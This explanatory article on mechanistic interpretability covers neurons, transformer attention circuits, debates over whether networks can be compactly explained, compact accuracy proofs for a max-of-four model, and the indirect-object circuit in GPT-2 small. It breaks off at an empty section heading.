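# Explaining neural networks through circuits and modules

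## What a neural network is made of and the levels at which it can be explained

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Such programs recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and run chatbots. Engineers design the layout of the steps and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. Those rules result from training, which adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all these numbers without understanding how it works.

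Mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The paper repeats a comparison by the researcher Chris Olah with the reverse engineering of a compiled program. An engineer can read all the machine instructions, but has to recover the variables and procedures behind them before the program makes sense. In a neural network, the counterparts of variables and procedures would be intermediate parts, larger than a single number and smaller than the whole network. Researchers disagree about how far such parts exist and how much they explain.

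### Weights and activations

The basic building block is a unit, or neuron. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant known as the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, the unit computes

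a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how strongly each input affects the unit. Training fixes the weights and the bias b, which are also called parameters, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. The result a is an activation, a number that the network computes for one particular input.

A standard textbook example is the exclusive-or function, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it. As the second input goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise if the first input is 0 and fall if it is 1. A weighted sum gives the second input the same weight in both cases, so it cannot rise in one and fall in the other.

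Two neurons between the input and the output are enough. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, give a solution with nine numbers:

| Unit | First weight | Second weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A (reads the two inputs) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron B (reads the two inputs) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Output (reads A and B, without ReLU) | 1 | −2 | 0 |

This table is a weight-level account: it lists the weights and elementary operations without grouping them into larger parts. It is also complete, since anyone can use it to work out what the network does with each possible input:

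| Inputs | Activation of A | Activation of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are whole because they were chosen by hand for the textbook. Other sets of weights compute the same function, and Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville warn that training would usually not arrive at whole numbers.

### The parts of a transformer

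Most current research on explaining networks studies the transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To process text, a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from each vector and adds the result to that vector. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine its prediction of the next token.

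The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all layers use to exchange information and that does no processing of its own. The stream is a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Because every layer only adds to it, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier parts of the network have contributed. A researcher can therefore separate the sum into its terms and examine what each part added.

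If someone rotated the stream's whole space, and made the matching rotation to every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. This means no individual entry is special, so anything meaningful in the stream is more likely to lie along a direction, a particular combination of entries, than in a single entry.

Two kinds of component read from the stream and write to it. One is the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately and works much like the exclusive-or network. One matrix of weights forms a weighted sum for each neuron, a non-linear function acts on each sum, and a second matrix turns the resulting activations into a vector that the layer adds to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Single neurons do have a special standing here, because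 the non-linear function acts on each one separately, and this gives some reason to hope that individual neurons will have individual meanings.

The attention head moves information from some positions in the text to others. Each head has four weight matrices, by convention Q, K, V and O (for query, key, value and output). Let *a* be the stream vector at the position that the head is updating, and *s* the vector at a position from which it might fetch something, usually an earlier one. Leaving aside a constant scaling factor, the head computes two things:

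score = (Q*a*) · (K*s*) = *a*ᵀ(QᵀK)*s*

message = O(V*s*) = (OV)*s*

The head does this for every available source position and converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. It then multiplies each message by its share and adds the total to the stream at *a*. The shares depend on Q and K only through their product, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. This circuit determines where the head fetches information from. The product of O and V, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there and how it writes that information. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs.

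Separating the two circuits lets researchers predict particular mistakes. For example, a head in a one-layer model might help complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit links "in" and "at" back to the earlier word "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit receives nothing from the position of "in" or "at", so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often observed such errors in their models.

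Those models were very small, with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. The researchers reported much less success in understanding MLP layers. Many newer models also change the basic parts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Llama 3, whose MLP neurons multiply two weighted sums together, and DeepSeek-V3, which divides its MLP layers into many "experts" and uses only a few for any one token.

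### From single weights to whole algorithms

The full graph of a network's computations shows exactly what causes its outputs, but it is usually too large to interpret directly (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*). Researchers therefore keep only the parts that matter most for a behaviour, or group several parts into one. They can do this at several scales, and the exclusive-or network is small enough to show what each scale adds.

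The smallest part is a single weight, such as the −2 between neuron B and the output. The weight alone shows only that activity in B lowers the output, not why the value is −2 rather than −1.

The next level is neurons and attention heads. This example has no attention heads, only two neurons. The activation of neuron A equals the number of inputs that are on, and neuron B is active only when both inputs are on.

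A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually taken to be a direction in activation space, the space with one axis for each neuron's activation. "How many inputs are on" and "both inputs are on" are features that each have their own neuron. The network also represents "at least one input is on", which has no neuron of its own. Subtracting B from A gives this feature, with values 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the four input combinations. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would miss it. Mueller and colleagues note that neurons can be listed straight from the network, but finding directions that combine them takes extra tools, such as a second trained model.

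A circuit is a subnetwork of parts and connections proposed to carry out a given behaviour. In this example, the circuit is the whole network. Neuron A counts the inputs that are on and passes the count to the output, which gives the correct answer in three of the four cases. Neuron B detects the fourth case, where the count is 2 but the answer should be 0, and the −2 cancels the count. We can also predict from this description that with B switched off, the outputs would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, with only the last one wrong, and the arithmetic confirms this.

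A module is a group of parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest, and that do a separable job. Two neurons are too few to divide this way. Suppose instead that two copies of the network sat side by side, each with its own pair of inputs. In the combined table of weights, every connection between the copies would be zero, and each copy would be a module.

The highest-level explanation is the whole algorithm in words or code, which here is to count the inputs that are on and subtract two if both are. The same weights equally fit "at least one" minus "both", since (A − B) − B equals A − 2B. So even knowing all nine numbers does not determine a single explanation in terms of parts. The shorter description "exactly one input is on" gives the right answer for every input, but it does not describe how this network gets there, and it would fit any other network that computes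 exclusive-or.

### Three claims about features and circuits

Whether large trained networks can be read in the same way is an empirical question. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made an influential case that they can in *Zoom In*, an essay based on years of work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The essay presented three claims, which the researchers called speculative. They compared these to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

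One claim is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them. The best-examined example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. Images generated to excite these neurons as much as possible contained curves, as did the photographs that excited them most. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, one neuron's response faded while the response of the neuron tuned to the next angle grew. They also set weights by hand based on their understanding of the mechanism, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence for one family of neurons, although the researchers acknowledged that it could not rule out rare cases in which something other than a curve excites them.

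Another claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, and its incoming weights favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues argued that such findings are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

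The remaining claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This claim had the least support. The researchers had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image networks, and they described this evidence as anecdotal. If universality were false, researchers could still study circuits, but what they learned from one network might be of little use for the next.

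More than six years later, none of the three has been established. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that features are directions a useful approximation in some settings, but they cite substantial evidence of representations that do not fit it. On universality, they find better support for the claim that similar algorithms recur across models than for the claim that internal representations converge.

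Three obstacles make large networks much harder to understand than the exclusive-or example. The first is polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so no single label fits them. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The second is distributed representation, in which each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, so no neuron can be understood alone. The third is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This overlap makes the features interfere with one another and hard to separate.

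A weight-level account avoids all three obstacles because it is complete and assigns no meanings to anything. Explanations in terms of neurons, heads, features, circuits or modules always omit some detail and may be wrong. The question is whether they still help us understand a trained network better than the weights do, and whether that remains true for networks with billions of weights.

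## Why a full list of weights falls short of an explanation

A reader can check all nine weights and biases of the exclusive-or network by hand, but a network that recognises photographs has millions. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers already have a complete description of such a network: every weight, every elementary operation and, for any input, every activation. Yet nobody they know feels able to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to that list. Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding requires a compact description, and that a network that has learned about a complicated world may not have one.

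### The compressibility argument

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, and nobody knows a short set of rules for playing it well, despite centuries of attempts to distil it into instruction books. The rules for playing Go well have a "heavy tail", meaning that after any small number of them, the remaining rules still carry a lot of information about how to play better, so a short summary describes a weak player.

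A network that plays Go well has to contain this complexity somewhere, and so does a network that recognises everyday objects. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. None of these facts follows from a general principle, so a person or a network has to store each one separately. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know about 30,000 categories of objects and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. They also cite attempts to shrink image classifiers, in which engineers as of 2019 could not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters. The smaller networks were no easier to understand.

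The recipe for training a network, by contrast, can fit into fewer than 100 lines of code. It consists of the network's layout, the measure of error that training reduces and the rule for adjusting the weights. Researchers can teach it to students, vary it and reuse it for new problems, whereas a finished set of weights is of little use beyond its original task. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that we understand the recipe far better than the network it produces. They advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn, since the connections that result from learning may be too complicated to describe.

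Many neuroscientists, encouraged by physics, hope for a description at a level between single cells and behaviour. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict what a gas will do, even though nobody can list the state of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works because the atoms are alike, interchangeable, and quick to lose all trace of their past. Each brain cell, by contrast, may be unique and carry traces of experience going back to birth. The weights of a trained network are similar to brain cells, since swapping two of them usually changes what the network computes. Lillicrap and Kording accept that simplified models can be useful for limited purposes, such as predicting eye movements, but they argue that a short model cannot perform a task whose subject matter has no short description.

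Lillicrap and Kording think it may still be possible to understand trained networks if someone finds a useful "intermediate language" for describing them. They propose a demanding test of such a language, which is whether engineers can use it to write a network for image recognition or Go directly, without any training. They also think such a language may not exist, in which case researchers should try to prove that it doesn't.

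The argument gives most reason to doubt that a short explanation could cover everything a network does. It gives less reason to doubt short explanations of particular behaviours, because a network can store thousands of unrelated facts and still use one simple mechanism to retrieve them.

### What a short explanation leaves out

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can work with may be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller.

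Hendrycks and Hiscott worry mainly about safety. Researchers can shorten a description by keeping only a model's core features, but this leaves out the long tail of unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. They think that much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, and that dangerous failures tend to occur in them. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. An explanation that covers only typical pedestrians would do little to explain why a self-driving car fails to notice an unusual one.

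Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down, as weather forecasters do when they study pressure systems and ignore individual molecules. They do not recommend going back to the weights. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a characteristic such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. These patterns are also intermediate parts, so the disagreement is about which parts to study and how much detail to expect from them.

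### The case for functional organisation

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability, although its inventors present it as an alternative. Kästner and Crook think researchers should study a complex network much as biologists study an organism. Researchers would look for its functional organisation, meaning the components that matter for its behaviour and how they work together. To do this, they break an ability down into smaller functions, assign each function to a part of the network, and rebuild the ability from those parts to check their analysis.

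The main example is the family of curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm takes only a few sentences to describe. Simple filters respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. The next neurons combine these responses to detect short lines, and later ones combine the lines into rough curves, then clean ones. To check that the neurons weren't recognising only certain curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons still responded. A version of the circuit with weights set by hand passed a small-scale form of the test that Lillicrap and Kording proposed.

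The description can be so short because many of the circuit's neurons do the same job at different angles, so one account covers them all. Kästner and Crook give the same answer to the worry that a model like GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, is too complex to explain. Examining the parameters one at a time would be impossible, but it would also be unnecessary if the same patterns keep recurring. They add that an explanation can be useful without describing individual parameters.

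The curve circuit shows that a mechanism with many weights can still have a short explanation, but it is a favourable case. Lillicrap and Kording already accept that compact models are possible where the subject matter is simple, and the geometry of curves is much simpler than everything there is to know about balloons.

A second example, involving an unusual case, comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, a mistake nobody had expected from ordinary reliability testing. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it. The researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and allows researchers to predict similar ones with other labels. A description that leaves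 out nearly all the weights can therefore still cover an unusual case, though one success does not show how many dangerous cases such descriptions would catch. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that the work is slow and expensive, and that only further research can show how far any given network can be divided into parts.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, answer the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist by arguing that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a brain cell as a single step in explaining behaviour, and then explain the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither level is more real than the other. In a transformer, a researcher can similarly treat an attention head as one part or as a product of four matrices. Williams and colleagues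 would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. By this standard, several divisions of the same network can be useful at once, which makes it harder to say when one of them is wrong.

### What makes an explanation good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree with Lillicrap and Kording that understanding is closely related to compression. They add that compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document and no easier to understand. They set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

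- It is about the network itself, as opposed to the larger software system around it.
- It refers to things that really exist inside the network.
- It gives a causal chain from input to output with no gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. The description "exactly one input is on" is only behaviourally faithful to the exclusive-or network.

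A weight-level account meets all four conditions. For any input, someone can write down every multiplication and addition that leads to the output, and this record amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), therefore collects further criteria from the philosophy of science and applies them to this record. The table lists the main criteria.

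| Criterion | Meaning | Does the weight-level account meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits what people have observed | Yes |
| Precision | Rules out many other possible outcomes | Yes |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could fail | Yes |
| Unification | Connects many observations | No, it treats each input separately |
| Simplicity | Compresses what it explains | No, it keeps every weight |
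| Fruitfulness | Predicts new observations | No |
| Hard to vary | Stops working if someone changes its details | No, a small change to one weight usually makes little difference |

Unlike a record of one computation, a full list of weights can be used to predict the network's output for any new input, so one could argue that the list is fruitful. But the only way to get this prediction is to run the network, which doesn't help someone who wants to know in advance how it will behave across millions of inputs.

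Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between valid explanations. They define the last of these mathematically. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*.

Any small edit that makes the explanation more accurate must then add at least as much complexity as it gains in accuracy. The definition doesn't specify how to measure complexity. One could count the parts an explanation mentions, count the bits needed to write it down, or measure the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently. Counting parts is especially unreliable, because one part may be far more complicated than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability still lacks a settled measure of simplicity,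 so we have no general way to calculate how much better an explanation in terms of parts is than a full list of weights.

The enterprise also depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. Its weaker form is that humans can understand most of what matters for a network's behaviour. The alternative is that networks rely heavily on "alien concepts" that no explanation could make clear to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts concern this assumption.

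### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured both how accurate an explanation is and how much work it saves, using one very simple task. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, no MLP layer and a residual stream with 32 entries, for a total of 8,320 weights. Training used fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Across all possible inputs, the models average 99.92% accuracy.

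The researchers examined one model in detail and then confirmed their findings on the rest. At the position of the last number, the model's head uses a two-step algorithm in which it attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The QK circuit, which determines where the head fetches information from, gives larger numbers higher scores, almost regardless of which number comes last. Each step up adds about 1.24 to the score. Because the head converts scores into shares of attention with an exponential function, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The OV circuit, which determines what the head copies, mainly raises the output score of whichever number the head attends to.

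A difficult input such as 39, 39, 40, 39 shows how the two steps work together. At the average rate, the 40 has a weight of about 3.4 against 1 for each 39, so it gets 53% of the attention and the three 39s share the other 47%. The head copies the numbers in these proportions, so 40 comes out slightly ahead of 39. When the numbers are further apart, the largest gets nearly all the attention.

This description leaves out several details that matter very little. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. The rows are so similar that a single list of 64 rising values nearly reproduces the whole table. The order of the numbers slightly affects the scores, but when the researchers removed this effect, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but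 this only matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

Gross and colleagues then used this understanding to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy. Each proof combines a calculation on the model's weights with a general theorem guaranteeing that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. For any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, they assume that it lowers accuracy as much as possible, so the bound holds however that part actually behaves.

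| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the model as three interacting paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use a fuller interpretation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

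The second proof separates the model into the QK circuit, the OV circuit and a direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the output further toward a wrong answer than repeats of the worst one. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes that they appear in the worst possible order. These simplifications make the proof about four million times shorter and lower the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

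For the third proof, Gross and colleagues also use what they learned about each path. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so they can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and consider only its most harmful member. They work out the worst contribution of each path separately, even though these worst cases may never occur together. If an input contains another number too close to the largest, they count the model's answer as wrong.

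These steps make the proof another 16 times shorter, but the guaranteed accuracy drops to 70.2%. The explanation cannot rule out a mistake for nearly 30% of inputs, although the models actually make mistakes on fewer than 0.1%. Many of the unsettled inputs require comparing close numbers, such as 39 and 40. This makes Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection measurable, since shortening the explanation first removes the guarantee for cases where the model has the least room for error.

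The same experiment also shows that understanding a model can strengthen a proof about it without making the proof noticeably longer. Gross and colleagues knew that some quantities in the model barely change from one input to another. They split such a quantity into its average, which they could calculate, and a small remainder, for which they assumed the worst case. Without this step, the third proof is about as long but guarantees only 34.9%, half as much.

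The last column of the table measures how much each proof leaves unexplained. It counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the proof is right about the model's structure. Treating the model as a black box leaves 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. Dividing it into paths leaves three tables of 64 by 64 values, for attention, copying and the direct path, and two small tables for position. Together these hold nearly 13,000 values, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained.

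The 8,320 weights also come to about 2¹³, so by this count even the fuller interpretation is no shorter than the list of weights. It does shorten the reasoning needed to get from a description of the model to a conclusion about its behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording judge understanding by the length of the description, but drawing conclusions from even a short list of numbers can take trillions of operations.

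The advantage grows with the size of the task. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The proof based on three paths guarantees 88.4% accuracy and takes less than two minutes.

### Why small leftovers weaken the guarantee

Across proof strategies, those that use more understanding give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues explain this by comparing an explanation to a compressed file. Unless the model can be compressed without loss, a shorter explanation will omit something, and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever is missing. Among proofs of the same type, however, better explanations give stronger guarantees. For example, some proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, and they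 tend to guarantee more for models whose tables are close to that pattern. The relationship is loose, but it suggests that a guarantee can test how well an explanation fits a particular model.

The most serious difficulty is that small errors can build up. The model multiplies four matrices to produce the table of attention scores, and the researchers can approximate the finished table closely with one simple pattern. Approximating each matrix separately would take less computation because it avoids calculating the full table, but each approximation has a small error, and these errors combine when the matrices are multiplied. The combined error stays small in the actual models, but the researchers have no short argument for why, so their proof has to allow for the possibility that all the errors reinforce one another.

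Suppose that 32 leftover terms each have a size of 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.6. Without knowing the signs, we have to allow for a sum of 3.2, more than five times as much. Each further multiplication can widen the gap by a similar factor. In the attention scores, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

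Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. If so, part of what a network does would be hard to compress even on a task as simple as finding the largest number, which requires no stored facts. The problem would be worse in large models, where errors can build up over many layers. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which would treat the leftovers as random noise. This standard would be closer to that of most sciences, but it would give weaker assurance about rare failures.

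The researchers also could not shorten one step of the proof. The OV circuit has to copy any of 64 numbers through a residual stream with only 32 entries, and the only way they found to check that it does so was to multiply out all the matrices involved. They took this as a sign that they did not fully understand how the copying works. They also acknowledged that writing the proofs had not led to any fundamentally new insight into the models.

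Later researchers have extended the method to other small networks. In 2024, for example, Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes clock arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a promising way to evaluate explanations, because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity and can be applied to a causal explanation from any source. In May 2025, however, they wrote that nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, in which superposition adds further noise.

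## Finding the subnetwork behind a behaviour

For language models too large for such proofs, researchers rely on experiments. They pick one narrow behaviour and look for the heads and layers that produce it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual routine. Researchers collect prompts that bring out the behaviour and choose a metric for it. They then decide what counts as a part of the network, and remove parts and connections until only those necessary for the behaviour remain.

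The best-known result is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

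### Swapping activations between prompts

To test a part, researchers need a second prompt that closely resembles the first but lacks the information they are studying. Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The sentence still needs a name at the end, but no name is repeated, so there is no single right answer.

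In activation patching, researchers run the model on the original prompt *x*, replace the activation *z* of one part with the value *z*′ that it had on the second prompt, and let the rest of the network carry on from there. With *m* as the measure of the behaviour, the effect of the part is

effect(*z*) = *m*(*x* with *z* replaced by *z*′) − *m*(*x*).

A large negative effect means the part was helping the model choose "Mary". Mueller and colleagues trace the method to causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020.

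Researchers can also switch a part off by setting its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary choice, and later parts may depend on the usual output. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over the three-name prompts. This removes information that varies between those prompts, such as which names appear, but keeps information they share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

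Activation patching shows that a head matters but not where its influence goes. A head in layer 7 might raise the score of "Mary" directly, or it might change what a head in layer 9 attends to. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test a single connection between a sending head and a receiving part:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output taken from the second prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, so that the change cannot travel through them.
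3. Record the input that the receiving part would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert only that recorded input, and let everything after it recompute.

The resulting change in the logit difference measures how much the connection matters.

### How GPT-2 small chooses "Mary"

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Path patching showed that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the two names' scores. Three of them, the name movers, attend from the final word "to" back to "Mary" and copy that name. To check the copying, the researchers passed names directly through each head's OV circuit. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

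The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching into their queries led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, and the same procedure led from those to earlier heads. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
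| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", collect this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
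| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers are off |

The algorithm finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that the negative name movers make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) pass on two kinds of information: which name to avoid and which position to avoid. The researchers separated them by taking these heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which the names were random or the positions of the two names were swapped. The resulting logit difference was close to

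2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each signal counts as 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 if the name is random. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. When the researchers reversed both signals, the difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

The full list of weights is enough to calculate that the model will answer "Mary", but it doesn't identify these four heads as a group or show that reversing their output would reverse the answer. The circuit also suggests how to cause a mistake. If the model rules out whichever name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should lead to more wrong answers. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part where John hands something over. The model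 rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let *M* be the whole model and *C* the circuit, run with the output of every head outside the circuit replaced by that head's average output. *F* is the average logit difference, and *C* \ *K* is the circuit without the set of parts *K*.

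- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. The circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness: for every set *K* of parts in *C*, |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| is small. The circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same parts.
- Minimality: for every part *v* in *C*, there is a set *K* of other parts in *C* for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large. Each part makes a difference in at least some situation.

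Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them. A circuit containing just one is faithful but not complete, because switching off that mechanism stops the circuit from working, while the full model still works using the other. A circuit containing both is complete, and it is also minimal, because each part of one mechanism matters once the other is switched off.

The 26-head circuit's logit difference differs from the model's by 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour. Every head passes the minimality test, though some change the result by only about 1%. The circuit does less well on completeness. It did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

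They also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, so it would be the better explanation if faithfulness were the only criterion. But when they removed whole classes of heads from both, the full model kept working much better than the small circuit.

The backup name movers explain much of this gap. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They had expected the behaviour to collapse. Before the intervention, four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like name movers, while the rest did various things, such as attending equally to both names. The researchers guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

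Backup heads are a problem for any method that tests one part at a time. If removing a part has little effect, that can mean the part does nothing, or that it does a great deal but something else can replace it. The set of important parts also changes as soon as researchers begin removing them.

### Pruning the graph automatically

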